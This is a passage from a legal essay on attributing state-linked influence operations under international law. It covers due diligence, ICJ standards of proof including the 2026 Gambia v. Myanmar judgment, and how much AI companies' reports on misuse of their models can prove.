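The disagreement is partly about where to start. The UK looks for state practice specific to cyberspace, while its opponents start from *Corfu Channel*, which stated the duty in general terms, and from states' agreement that existing international law applies online. Mikanagi adds that a United Nations working group confirmed in 2021 that voluntary norms do not replace or alter legal obligations, so the word "should" in those norms cannot cancel an existing duty. Antonio Coco (one of Chen's co-authors) and Talita Dias argue that a patchwork of protective duties applies in cyberspace whether or not states agree on a concept of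 "cyber due diligence".

The opponents have the better argument if the general duty is as broad as the sentence in *Corfu Channel*. But its breadth is also in doubt. The International Law Commission took up due diligence in 2025 and appointed the New Zealand barrister Penelope Ridings to lead the work. A summary of one of her lectures raises the question of whether the ICJ has opened the way to a general duty not to harm other states, or treats diligence only as a standard attached to particular duties. Her first report, dated March 2026, surveys material since the late nineteenth century, and a second is to follow. For now, a claimant could hold France or Japan to what each has said about the duty, but against the UK it would first have to show that the law imposes one.

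### The state where the operators are

If the United States wanted China to stop the company behind the data-centre comments, it would do better to send OpenAI's report to China in a diplomatic note than to rely on the report being public, because Japan's formula refers to a notification from another state. The note would need account details that allowed China to find the company, because OpenAI's report does not name it. China could not simply reply that it knew nothing. If its inquiries identified the company, the provincial governments that hire it would clearly have influence over it, because they could threaten to take their business elsewhere.

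Timing is a problem, however. Albania had almost two hours to warn the ships, but an AI company usually publishes its findings after closing the accounts, when much of the campaign may be over. China could not have a duty to prevent comments that were already online when it received the warning. The note would matter for whatever the company behind the comments did next, perhaps with the backup accounts that its strategy report recommended.

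The claim would probably fail anyway for lack of serious harm, since the comments apparently never caught on. For the campaign defending Rudnev, the difficulty would be showing that Pakistan had enough influence over the person who ran it from there. OpenAI does not report that Pakistan's government paid or supported that person, so the government had no known funding to withdraw. It could use its ordinary police powers, but how far due diligence requires a state to do that is unsettled.

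### The state where the AI company or platform is based

The user in the Takaichi case was probably in China, but the model belonged to an American company and the target was Japanese. Japan might therefore ask whether the United States had allowed its territory to be used against Japan. In 2020 more than a hundred international lawyers signed a statement on cyberattacks against hospitals. It covered operations from a state's territory or from infrastructure under its jurisdiction or control. On that approach, an operation that used American servers could be covered.

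ChatGPT's only help in that case was editing a status report, which did Japan no harm. An American platform that hosted the posts would be more directly connected to any injury. But OpenAI and the platforms are not state organs, so their knowledge does not automatically count as the American government's. The government would have to learn of the operation from the company, a published report or Japan. By then the company has often closed the accounts, leaving little for the government to do.

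Japan would have a better case if it had told Washington about the accounts and a platform knew about them but kept them open. The United States could at least pass on the information and ask the platform to investigate. It could not excuse a breach by replying that American free speech law prevented it from ordering the accounts' removal, because domestic law never excuses a breach of international law. But due diligence requires only reasonable steps, which probably do not include ordering a company to delete political speech.

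China may have no way to stop the misuse of an open-weight model such as Qwen once it is released, so a claimant would have to object to China allowing the release at all. Knowing that someone may misuse a model is much less specific than knowing that a particular channel is mined.

### What a finding of omission is worth

A claimant who relies on a state's failure to stop an operation does not have to find a contract with the operators, an order to them or the person who gave it. If the claim succeeds, the state is responsible for its own wrongful failure to act. It has to end that failure, which in practice means acting against the operators, and it may owe reparation.

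The reparation can be substantial. In its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 9 April 1949, the ICJ held that Albania was responsible for the explosions and the deaths, not just for its failure to warn, and had to compensate Britain, which was claiming £875,000. In that case, a warning could have kept the ships out of the minefield. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, by contrast, the ICJ awarded no compensation for the failure to prevent genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted it by acting. A state that blames a lost referendum on foreign trolls would have similar trouble showing that the result would have been different if the trolls' government had shut them down.

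A finding that a state failed to stop a campaign also does not make the posts acts of the state. It does not establish that the government ran the campaign, which is usually the accusation that matters politically. The due diligence duty is also easy to satisfy after a warning. A government that shuts down a troll farm as soon as it receives a diplomatic note has, as far as anyone can prove, done what the duty requires, even if it secretly commissioned the work. The claimant would still need evidence of that commission, such as a contract.

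## How much proof is required

A state that wants to rely on a contract between another state's ministry and a troll farm usually has no copy of it, because the ministry and the troll farm keep the copies. How much this matters depends on the burden of proof (who has to prove a fact), the standard of proof (how convincing the evidence must be) and the method of proof (what kinds of evidence and reasoning can establish it). The Articles on State Responsibility do not deal with any of these. The rules come mostly from court decisions, and governments acting outside court have very few rules to follow.

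### Who has to prove what

A state that brings a case has to prove the facts it relies on. The ICJ refused to reverse this burden in the genocide case *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), according to Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026). Even if the respondent offers no evidence, the court must examine the claimant's evidence, and the claimant must lose if none of it is persuasive.

A respondent that stays silent still takes a risk. Just Security distinguishes the legal burden from the tactical choices a respondent faces once the claimant's evidence looks strong. The respondent can attack that evidence, offer its own, suggest another explanation, or accept a higher chance of losing. Suppose Japan produced a staff list that named the user in the Takaichi case as a serving police officer, and a superior's message assigning the campaign. China would not have to prove that the list was a forgery,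 but if it said nothing, the judges would have only Japan's evidence to consider.

Some writers would put the burden of proof on the state whose networks an operation came from, because that state can more easily find out what happened. Chen and colleagues do not think this is the law. The Chinese members of their group cite a warning in a 2015 United Nations expert report that signs that an operation came from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Reversing the burden would also produce odd results for influence operations. Pakistan, for example, would have to prove that it had nothing to do with the person who ran the accounts defending Rudnev.

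The ICJ has been more flexible when a claimant has to prove that something did not happen. In *Diallo* (2010), which concerned a Guinean businessman whom the Congo had arrested and expelled, it said that a claimant cannot generally be expected to prove that a public authority did not follow a procedure, because the authority can normally produce the paperwork if it did. This is little help with a covert campaign, where the claimant has to prove that an order or an employment relationship exists.

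### From prima facie to fully conclusive

Chen and colleagues describe four standards of proof that scholars have found in international cases. The ICJ has never adopted the list and often names no standard, so the examples in the table are approximate.

| Standard | What the evidence must do | Nearest example at the ICJ |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie | Support the claim unless the other side rebuts it | *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, interim order (2020) |
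| Preponderance of evidence | Outweigh the opposing evidence | *Minquiers and Ecrehos* (1953) |
| Clear and convincing | Make the claim highly probable | *Nicaragua* (1986) |
| Fully conclusive | Leave the judges fully convinced | *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) |

The 2020 order required Myanmar to protect the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, while the case continued. To issue it, the court needed only prima facie jurisdiction and a plausible claim, and it did not decide whether genocide had happened. In *Minquiers and Ecrehos*, the court compared the strength of France's and Britain's claims to some islets in the English Channel. It did not use the word "preponderance", but comparing claims suits a dispute in which neither side accuses the other of serious wrongdoing.

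*Nicaragua* is closer to a covert influence case. The United States had stopped taking part in the proceedings, but the court said it still needed "convincing evidence" of the facts, so far as the nature of the case allowed.

*Oil Platforms* (2003), in which the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked its ships, shows how much proof the court can demand. An American warship had struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines. The court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and found that the United States had not proved Iran was responsible for the mine. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the court had not said what standard it was applying. She thought judges generally agreed that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence.

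In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, a genocide case, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and applied the same standard to whether the acts were Serbia's. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, which arose from the same massacre, the court instead required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

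The court has avoided the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" because it is associated with criminal trials. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the court's own standard is indistinguishable from it in practice.

### Inference when the other state holds the facts

A claimant can use documents, official statements, inquiries, expert testimony and digital forensics. Chen and colleagues point out that digital evidence, like any other evidence, is only as valuable as the inferences it supports. The same is true of analysis by AI tools, which can sort large volumes of data. Whoever relies on that analysis must still justify each step from the data to the conclusion, which is difficult if nobody can explain how the tool reached its result.

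The leading case on inference is *Corfu Channel*, in which Britain could not search Albania's files to find out who knew about the mines. The ICJ reasoned that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, so it allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". But Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof, and the inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". The court gave special weight to a series of connected facts that lead logically to a single conclusion.

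The court accepted only one of Britain's two main accusations. To show that Albania had colluded in the minelaying, Britain called Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, who said he had seen two Yugoslav ships loading mines. Part of his account came from other people, whom the judges never heard, and the court held that such a grave charge needed more certainty. The lookout posts and the night-time experiment were enough to prove the lesser accusation, that Albania knew about the minefield.

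The court's reason for accepting inferences applies to only part of the evidence about an influence operation. The contract, the staff list and the orders are in the accused state, but the posts and account records may be on the computers of foreign companies, where the claimant has a better chance of getting them. A court may be less willing to accept inferences from a claimant that has not tried to get those records. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Bosnia wanted the full minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, parts of which Serbia had blacked out. The court declined to order Serbia to produce them, noting that Bosnia already had extensive documents from the Yugoslavia tribunal.

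The ICJ has generally been cautious about treating a refusal to produce documents as evidence in itself. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld its naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from this beyond what the events at sea showed. In the Bosnian case, the court said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions from the missing passages.

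### The evidence in The Gambia v. Myanmar

The court returned to all these questions in November 2026. The Gambia had sued Myanmar in 2019 over its army's "clearance operations" against the Rohingya. The hearings ran from 12 to 29 January 2026, according to *ICJ*, a page about the case by IIMM, the United Nations body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness.

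On 19 November the ICJ held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Trapp (2026) points out in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* that the court had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. The judges discussed "questions of proof" in paragraphs 78 to 131 of *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026), giving one paragraph to the burden of proof, one to the standard of proof and 49 to the weight of different kinds of evidence.

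The court repeated that genocide requires fully conclusive evidence and that the certainty needed depends on how serious the allegation is. Milanovic reports that it did so even though one of its members, Judge Hilary Charlesworth, had invited it to change its approach. The Gambia did not ask for a lower standard at the end of the hearings. Its lawyer Philippe Sands told the judges that what remained was whether they were "fully convinced" (Courthouse News, 2026).

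In Milanovic's view, most of the court's discussion of evidence restates its earlier positions. The judges considered witnesses who testified in court separately from those who gave written statements. The form of evidence matters because the court has given some kinds more weight than others. In *DRC v. Uganda* (2005), it preferred contemporaneous evidence from people with direct knowledge, and was wary of material prepared specially for the case or drawn from a single source. It had also held in *Nicaragua* that statements by senior officials are particularly valuable when they admit something unfavourable to their own state.

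Besides witness testimony, The Gambia's evidence included satellite imagery and the reports of two United Nations investigations, as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* records. One investigation, the Fact-Finding Mission, interviewed refugees, but Myanmar never allowed it into the country. The other, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), collects evidence that prosecutors can use.

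Myanmar objected to the Mission's use of anonymous witnesses. It argued that The Gambia was in effect making Myanmar disprove the reports. According to Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), Myanmar also warned more broadly against outsourcing the court's work to bodies that are not courts.

The judges examined how each body had worked to decide how much weight to give its reports. The Mission had made findings where it had "reasonable grounds to believe" something, a standard well below the court's own, and Milanovic reports that the court therefore treated those findings with some caution. But the court also considered the Mission's methods rigorous, and on the whole thought the Mission more credible than similar sources it had relied on before. The court gave considerable weight to the IIMM's reports because the IIMM had collected its evidence with the criminal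 standard in mind.

That approach answers most of Myanmar's objection. A report that used a lower standard of proof can still help prove a fact to a higher standard if other evidence supports it, just as several imperfect witnesses can be convincing together. The court would have reversed the burden of proof only if it had accepted the reports because Myanmar failed to refute them.

The judges considered Myanmar's failure to co-operate in paragraphs 128 to 131, under evidential weight rather than in their paragraph on the burden of proof. The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* reports The Gambia's complaint. On that basis, non-co-operation affects how much the available evidence proves, but the claimant must still produce some. This fits the distinction Just Security drew during the hearings between losing because one has the burden of proof and losing because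 one has left strong evidence unanswered.

### Why the judges disagreed

Nobody produced an order to destroy the Rohingya, so The Gambia had to prove intent from a pattern of conduct. Under *Bosnia v. Serbia* and *Croatia v. Serbia*, a pattern was enough only if genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from it. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, the majority were "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces intended to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya population.

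The six dissenters did not doubt that those forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they argued that forced displacement and collective punishment each reasonably explained the forces' conduct too. If either did, intent to destroy was not the only reasonable inference, and The Gambia had not proved genocide.

Green (2026), in *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, finds the lesser explanations implausible on the facts. The court found that soldiers systematically shot at people who were fleeing, and that Myanmar destroyed villages and encouraged other ethnic groups to settle on the land. A plan to drive people out explains the destroyed villages quite well, but it does not explain well why soldiers shot people who were already leaving. Collective punishment explains the shooting better, so the dissenters' argument does not depend on displacement alone.

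The majority also accepted that other motives can exist alongside genocidal intent, according to Free Press Journal's *The International Court Of Justice’s Verdict On The Rohingya Genocide* (2026). An army can want both to defeat insurgents and to destroy a group. The dissenters' objection still holds, because the claimant has to prove that the army intended to destroy the group, and evidence that fits the aim of defeating insurgents equally well does not prove that.

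Commentators have since argued about how much the court changed. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, criticise a "new approach" that makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Milanovic agrees that the judges disagreed mainly about proving intent, but the standard itself is the one the court used in 2007. Both descriptions can be right. The judges split nine to six when applying the same wording to the same evidence, so the standard leaves a good deal to judgment.

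A claimant that proves its main accusation at the highest standard must still prove each of the others. The majority held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved that Myanmar imposed measures intended to prevent births, and by 14 votes to one they rejected its claim of direct and public incitement to genocide.

### What carries over to covert influence

In a case about fake accounts, the burden of proof would be the same, but the standard would probably be lower. The ICJ has never decided a case about an online influence campaign, but it requires more certainty for more serious allegations. Milanovic thinks that the "fully conclusive" standard also covers war crimes and crimes against humanity. Comments about electricity bills are far less serious than those crimes, and even election interference does not normally involve killing, so the "convincing evidence" standard from *Nicaragua*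 is a better guide. Propaganda connected to mass violence could require the higher standard, and the judges in the Myanmar case examined a military network on Facebook.

If a lower standard of proof applies to the wrongful act, it should also apply to attribution, since the court in *Bosnia v. Serbia* used the same standard for both. It would be strange to require a state to prove who ran a troll farm with more certainty than what the troll farm did.

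The "only reasonable inference" test is less likely to apply here, because the court developed it for genocidal intent. That may not help a claimant much, because in *Corfu Channel* the court also required an inference that left no room for reasonable doubt, even though the question was only whether Albania knew about the mines. Judges who have only circumstantial evidence will probably consider innocent explanations, whatever the alleged wrong. The data-centre company, for example, may have run the campaign to impress future clients.

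The number of inferences also matters. Suppose the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that the company wrote the comments. If it did, it is 80 per cent likely that a provincial office had given it an order of some kind, and if there was an order, it is 80 per cent likely that the order covered this campaign. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. These figures are invented, and courts do not calculate like this, but a case that depends on several facts that are each "probably" true can easily fall short of convincing evidence. A single order from the province could establish two of the three facts at once.

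The treatment of the two United Nations investigations should also apply here. A court would want to know how an investigator collected the evidence, how certain the investigator had to be before publishing a finding, and whether independent evidence supports the finding.

### When a state says its agents acted alone

A government faced with strong evidence about the operators may say they acted on their own. The European Court of Human Rights considered that possibility in *Carter v. Russia* (2021). Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, died in London in November 2006 after Andrei Lugovoi and Dmitri Kovtun poisoned him with rare, radioactive polonium-210. His widow, Marina Carter, brought the case.

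The court required proof beyond reasonable doubt, which under its case law can rest on sufficiently strong, clear and concordant inferences. It relied heavily on a British public inquiry. The two men had no known personal reason to kill Litvinenko, they had repeatedly tried to poison him, and the polonium pointed to state involvement. The court considered this a strong prima facie case that they were acting as agents of Russia.

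If they had instead been part of a rogue operation, Russia would have had the information needed to prove it. Russia made no serious attempt to provide that information and refused to hand over documents from its own investigation. The court drew inferences from this and, by six votes to one, held Russia responsible for the killing.

*Carter* goes further than the ICJ has. Parties to the European Convention on Human Rights must give the European Court of Human Rights all necessary facilities for its investigations, and that court has long expected governments to explain events that only they know about. The ICJ can ask for documents and formally note a refusal, but it has no comparable practice of treating the refusal as proof. China is not a party to the Convention, and Russia ceased to be one in September 2022.

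The reasoning might still persuade other judges, provided the claimant already has a strong case. In *Carter*, the use of polonium suggested that a state was involved, because private criminals do not ordinarily have access to it. Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, so the claimant would need other evidence, such as internal police figures in the prompts, before a government's silence counted against it. If the operators were police officers doing their unit's work, a claim that they had disobeyed orders would not help the government, because Article 7 applies even when officials disobey orders.

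### Governments acting outside court

Most accusations about influence operations never reach a court, so the accusing government decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough. States have not agreed on a standard. Germany's 2021 position paper asks for "a sufficient level of confidence", and the Czech Republic's 2024 paper asks for "a sufficient degree of certainty". Estonia wants reasonable rather than absolute certainty. By contrast, Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard. None of the four states specifies how much evidence is enough.

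Chen and colleagues describe a sliding scale as the prevailing view and consider a uniform standard impractical. On their scale, the more severe the response a government intends, the more proof it needs. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, like Judge Higgins, ties the proof required to the gravity of the alleged wrong. The two measures usually give similar results, because grave wrongs tend to provoke severe responses, but they can differ. Suppose a ministry posts one forged court judgment, and the target wants to suspend part of a trade agreement in return. The wrong is fairly small, if it is a wrong at all, but a mistake about who did it would be expensive for the accused state. Outside court, the severity of the response is the better measure, because it determines how much harm a false accusation does.

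The Chinese and European members of the group disagree about whether the law requires a minimum level of proof. The Europeans say it does not outside court, where a government acts at its own risk and a mistaken response may itself be unlawful. They also think the burden of proof, in its technical sense, applies only in proceedings before a third party. The Chinese members think the accusing state generally bears the burden even in a dispute between two governments, and should meet some threshold of evidence before it takes countermeasures or acts in self-defence. They concede that the threshold may be impossible to define clearly.

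The two views differ less in practice than they seem to, because a careful government would want good evidence under either. The difference matters when a government accuses the right state on weak evidence. Its response can be lawful on the European view, since the accused state really was responsible, but on the Chinese view it has acted without the evidence it should have had.

### Secret and stolen evidence

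Governments often announce that an operation was "highly likely" or "almost certain" to be the work of another state without publishing the evidence. According to Chen and colleagues, no state that has explained how international law applies online says the law requires disclosure. Russia comes closest, saying that states should not publicly blame one another without supplying the necessary technical evidence. The 2015 United Nations report said that accusations "should be substantiated", but not that the evidence must be public. Germany sees disclosure as a way to make an attribution more transparent and acceptable, not as a duty.

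The Chinese members of the group argue that undisclosed evidence increases the risk of false accusations and unjustified responses. They have a point, because nobody outside the accusing government can find its mistakes. But publishing the evidence can expose an informant or reveal which communications an intelligence service can read. The Chinese members accept that a false accusation may not be an internationally wrongful act if it only damages somebody's reputation.

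The sharpest disagreement is about evidence that a government obtained unlawfully. In November 1946 the British navy swept Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The ICJ held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on what the navy had found. No generally binding rule against using such evidence has emerged since.

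Suppose the intelligence service of a targeted state unlawfully breaks into a contractor's server in another country and copies the order for a campaign of fake comments. The Chinese members of the group think good faith means that the government should not in principle base a public attribution on the order, and that a unilateral response that depends on the order should not count as lawful. The Europeans think the government is responsible for the intrusion but can still use the order, and that the intrusion does not make its response unlawful if the attribution is correct.

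The European view fits Article 49 better, because the contractor's order is equally good evidence of responsibility however the targeted state obtained it. The Chinese view would discourage governments from hacking one another for proof, but it would also protect a state that keeps its contracts with troll farms well hidden.

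## What the findings of AI companies and platforms prove

A government can keep its contract with a troll farm secret, but it can't hide from a foreign company what the troll farm's staff type into that company's software. OpenAI can read the prompts and files that users give ChatGPT, and Meta can see who runs a Facebook page and which internet connection they use. The findings these companies publish may be the best evidence a targeted state has, but they are summaries of records that hardly anyone outside the companies has seen.

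### How a company reaches a finding

Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) wrote *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* for a NATO-accredited research centre on strategic communications and its Ukrainian counterpart. They divide the evidence about an influence operation into three kinds: technical, behavioural and contextual. Technical evidence consists of traces such as payments, website registrations and IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, for example whether their accounts post the same text within minutes of each other. Contextual evidence concerns what the posts say, when they appear and who would benefit. Each kind can come from public sources, a company's own records or classified intelligence, and few investigators have access to all three sources.

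An AI company can see parts of an influence operation that a social media platform cannot. X sees the posts and the accounts that publish them, while OpenAI sees the request for the posts, the unused drafts and any internal report that a user uploads for editing. But OpenAI cannot follow the text once the user copies it out of ChatGPT. To find out what happened next, its investigators have to search the internet for matching posts, much as an outsider would.

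An exact match between generated and posted text can be strong evidence, but only of where the text came from. Six of the seven tweets that a Rybar-linked user generated appeared on six X accounts, so coincidence was implausible. But OpenAI could not confirm how the text got from the user to those accounts. The user might have controlled the accounts, sent the tweets to a colleague or sold them to a client.

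Language and working hours help locate users. One group that OpenAI banned drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm, but it wrote its prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China rather than the traditional characters common in Hong Kong, and it kept mainland office hours. This is decent evidence that the users were on the mainland and lying about it, but it does not identify their employer.

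Investigators often combine several weak clues. Smith and colleagues examine a website belonging to a foundation that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, set up in Russia. The site shares an IP address with about 1,700 others, uses a cheap Russian registrar and gets its security certificates from a free provider that does not check identities. They accept that each feature is common among innocent sites, but argue that the combination increases confidence that the site belongs to a coordinated operation. The increase should be small, because people who choose cheap hosting tend to choose free certificates as well. Most of the support for their conclusion comes from the site's known tie to Prigozhin.

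The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, used better clues when it looked for websites that helped the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik get round a European Union ban. It counted a site only if at least two technical indicators matched. One indicator was a shared Google Analytics code, which means two sites send their visitor statistics to the same account. Unrelated owners have little reason to share an account.

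Smith and colleagues think financial records are often the strongest evidence, because money is harder to disguise than writing style. But investigators usually need a company's co-operation or police powers to get the records.

### How sure, and of what

Companies express their confidence in words that sound more exact than they are. Smith and colleagues compare several scales. On the British government's scale, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent. According to their comparison, Microsoft's threat analysts use "high confidence" for 60 to 79 out of 100, and "very high confidence" above that. When a judge reads "high confidence" in a Microsoft report, the finding might therefore have a two-in-five chance of being wrong.

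Other companies use other terms. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that accounts "likely originated from China" but gave no percentage. In its bulletins about removed YouTube channels, Google usually describes an operation as "linked to" a country, which indicates a connection but not its probability. In November 2025 Anthropic announced with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude for hacking. "State-sponsored" is a common phrase in security reports, but it has no fixed legal meaning, and American sponsorship of the contras did not by itself make their abuses American acts.

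Investigators can also be very confident in a finding that doesn't identify those responsible precisely enough to be useful. Smith and colleagues distinguish four degrees of precision. Investigators may be able to name only the country where the operators work, as OpenAI did for the Burke Institute campaign. With more evidence, they may connect the operators to an organisation, such as an army, without knowing whether the operation was government policy. A procurement contract might then show that the organisation was acting for a government. The most precise findings name the people who did the work and the authority under which they did it.

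OpenAI's "individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" fits the second of these degrees. That may be closer to legally sufficient than it looks, because Article 4 does not require a government policy, which Smith and colleagues treat as the missing element. A lawyer needs to know whether "associated" means employed.

Smith and colleagues also adapt a ten-stage scale by the American researcher Jason Healey, which runs from operations that a state prohibits to operations that its own staff carry out. In the middle stages, outsiders run the operations with different amounts of official help. The state "encourages" some as a matter of policy, "shapes" others through its officials' informal contact with the outsiders, and "coordinates" others by giving technical or tactical assistance. Operations that the state orders come after these on the scale.

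The Articles attribute conduct to the state only at the later stages of Healey's scale. Encouragement is not enough, and "state-coordinated" sounds like overall control, which the ICJ rejected as a test of state responsibility. An operation ordered by the state would normally satisfy Article 8. The scale also has a stage for rogue officials who act without their government's approval. Their conduct is still attributed to the state if they act in an official capacity.

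Using the scale, Smith and colleagues conclude with high confidence that a campaign about corruption in Ukraine was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia. Even if that conclusion were certain, it would show that Russia helped with the campaign, not that it ordered or effectively controlled it.

### The February 2026 finding, link by link

To treat the campaign against Sanae Takaichi as China's act based on OpenAI's report, Japan would need to connect the ChatGPT account to a person, that person to the police, the person's claims to real posts, and those posts to the state. OpenAI's evidence for each of these connections is very different.

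| Link | What OpenAI has published | What rests on its word | What it says it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account to person | That it banned one account linked to one individual | Who that individual is | Nothing specific |
| Person to police | The words "associated with Chinese law enforcement" | The whole basis for the association | Nothing specific |
| Claims to real activity | Screenshots of posts, a website logo and account creation dates | What the user wrote, and when | Many of the tactics, especially those used offline |
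| Activity to state | Similarities to campaigns that others had tied to Chinese police | That the user's reports describe police work | Whether some matching accounts belonged to a specific operation |

OpenAI does not publish the user's name, connection data or payment details. Several people in an office could have shared the login. Shared access would be a serious problem in a criminal trial of one officer, but much less of one in a claim against China, because it would not matter who typed if everyone with the password belonged to the same police unit.

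Japan would depend most on the link to the police, but OpenAI gives no reasons for it. OpenAI may have excellent evidence, such as an official email address or an uploaded staff document, or it may have inferred the link from the subject of the reports. Neither a reader nor a court with only OpenAI's published report could tell which.

OpenAI has much more evidence of the posts. The user's status report at the end of October 2025 named a Japanese hashtag that means roughly "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found a small number of posts using it, beginning in late October, on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. One Pixiv account had made all its posts on 27 October. A Blogspot account registered that month posted a doctored photograph of Takaichi with the representative of a nationalist group.

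A YouTube channel created on 27 October carried the same video of Takaichi three times. The first copy had an English title, the second had the original hashtag, and the third had a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, which other accounts had begun to use in November. OpenAI infers that the same operators had corrected their hashtag. By 28 November, none of the copies had more than four views.

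The hashtag is better evidence of the user's connection to the campaign because the campaign failed. If the hashtag had been trending, anybody in Japan could have copied it into a report and claimed credit. Instead, an outsider would have had to find posts that hardly anyone had seen, within days of their appearance. The user was therefore probably involved in the campaign or in contact with people who were. But the reader has only OpenAI's word that the user's report contained the hashtag and came so soon after the posts.

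The website revealscum.com is a weaker match. The user wrote that "cyber special operations" teams had built a site to publish personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Revealscum.com used the same phrase as its logo. OpenAI had exposed that site in May 2024 and connected it to Spamouflage, a large network of fake accounts that originated in China. The phrase is unusual enough to show that the user meant this site. But the site was public, so the user could have known its logo without helping to build it.

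The false reports of the dissident Jie Lijian's death raise a similar problem. The Chinese service of Voice of America described them in October 2023, and OpenAI found an X account, named as a funeral committee for Jie, that had posted an obituary that August. These sources confirm that somebody carried out the campaign the user described, but OpenAI says it cannot use the match to attribute the X account directly to a specific operation.

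Some matches concern details that would be harder to learn from the news. The user described creating Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names before the dissidents could join. OpenAI found five accounts there that appeared to impersonate the critic Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. The user also claimed that false complaints had led X to restrict Hui's real account. OpenAI found that the account was restricted, but only X could say whether the complaints were the reason.

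OpenAI relies partly on one X account to connect the Takaichi posts to the Chinese state. On 19 November 2025, this account posted five tweets with the original hashtag. Its only earlier activity was a burst of nine replies in January to a tweet in which Teacher Li quoted research by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted Li and the group and accused them of spying. Others had already tied Chinese public security forces to campaigns against both.

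This makes a common operator more likely, but shared targets do not prove a shared employer, since a contractor could have used one account for different clients. OpenAI's records help little because the Takaichi posts it found do not appear to have come from its models. The platforms that hosted the posts would have to say who controlled the accounts that posted them.

OpenAI has therefore published its best evidence on the user's connection to the campaign, but almost none on the user's connection to the police. Knowing the hashtag doesn't establish a connection to the police, because a private company's employee who ran the campaign would have known it as well as a police officer would.

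### When OpenAI could not name the institution

OpenAI was more cautious about the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign of June 2026. The users behind it asked for cartoons and short comments that accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. They wanted the cartoons to show Donald Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. They also asked for harassment of dissidents and for comments that used antisemitic stereotypes.

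Much of their other work resembled policing. They asked ChatGPT to assess the risks to public order from protests, school bullying, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also asked it to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. Still, OpenAI said it could not establish exactly which institution the users were affiliated with. It concluded only that they were probably supporting activities "aligned with the interests of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

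That conclusion is no use for attribution by itself, because a patriotic student, a company looking for government work and a police officer can all act in line with the party's interests. The police vocabulary suggests an officer, but a contractor that writes risk assessments for the police would use it too.

OpenAI's caution in June makes its February finding somewhat more credible. Vocabulary alone did not lead it to name the police for "Tech and Tariffs", so it probably had further evidence in February. But this is an inference about how carefully OpenAI works, and a court would want to see that evidence.

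OpenAI also connected "Tech and Tariffs" to X accounts that falsely claimed a leak of ChatGPT data had harmed their owners. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI based the connection on their behaviour. They repeatedly amplified the campaign's own accounts, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. The accounts that did so dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appeared to have suspended all of them independently of OpenAI, which supports the view that they were fake but not that they were Chinese.

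One account in the campaign had also shared images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that had earlier circulated in another operation from China. OpenAI said this did not conclusively establish a connection. Its caution was justified, because fake accounts often copy pictures from each other.

### Corroboration from Meta and the American charges

In August 2023, more than two years before the campaign against Takaichi, Meta publicly attributed the Spamouflage network to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta could examine Facebook and Instagram accounts that OpenAI could not, so its finding might independently support OpenAI's.

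How OpenAI reached its conclusion determines whether it is independent of Meta's. OpenAI notes that the Takaichi campaign's use of Blogspot and Pixiv resembled Spamouflage, and that the user's prompts led to a website OpenAI had already attributed to that network. If OpenAI identified the user as police mainly from evidence inside the account, the two companies reached similar conclusions from different records. If it relied on the resemblance to Spamouflage, it was partly repeating Meta's conclusion. Smith and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on an "inherited" attribution must also judge how trustworthy its source is.

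The American charges came from the Department of Justice, which in 2023 accused 34 officers of China's national police of harassing dissidents in the United States and elsewhere. The department alleged that they had used fake social media accounts, broken into livestreamed meetings, published a dissident's personal details, tried to recruit sympathetic influencers and recruited a security engineer at a Western communications company. Several of these methods appear in the ChatGPT user's reports.

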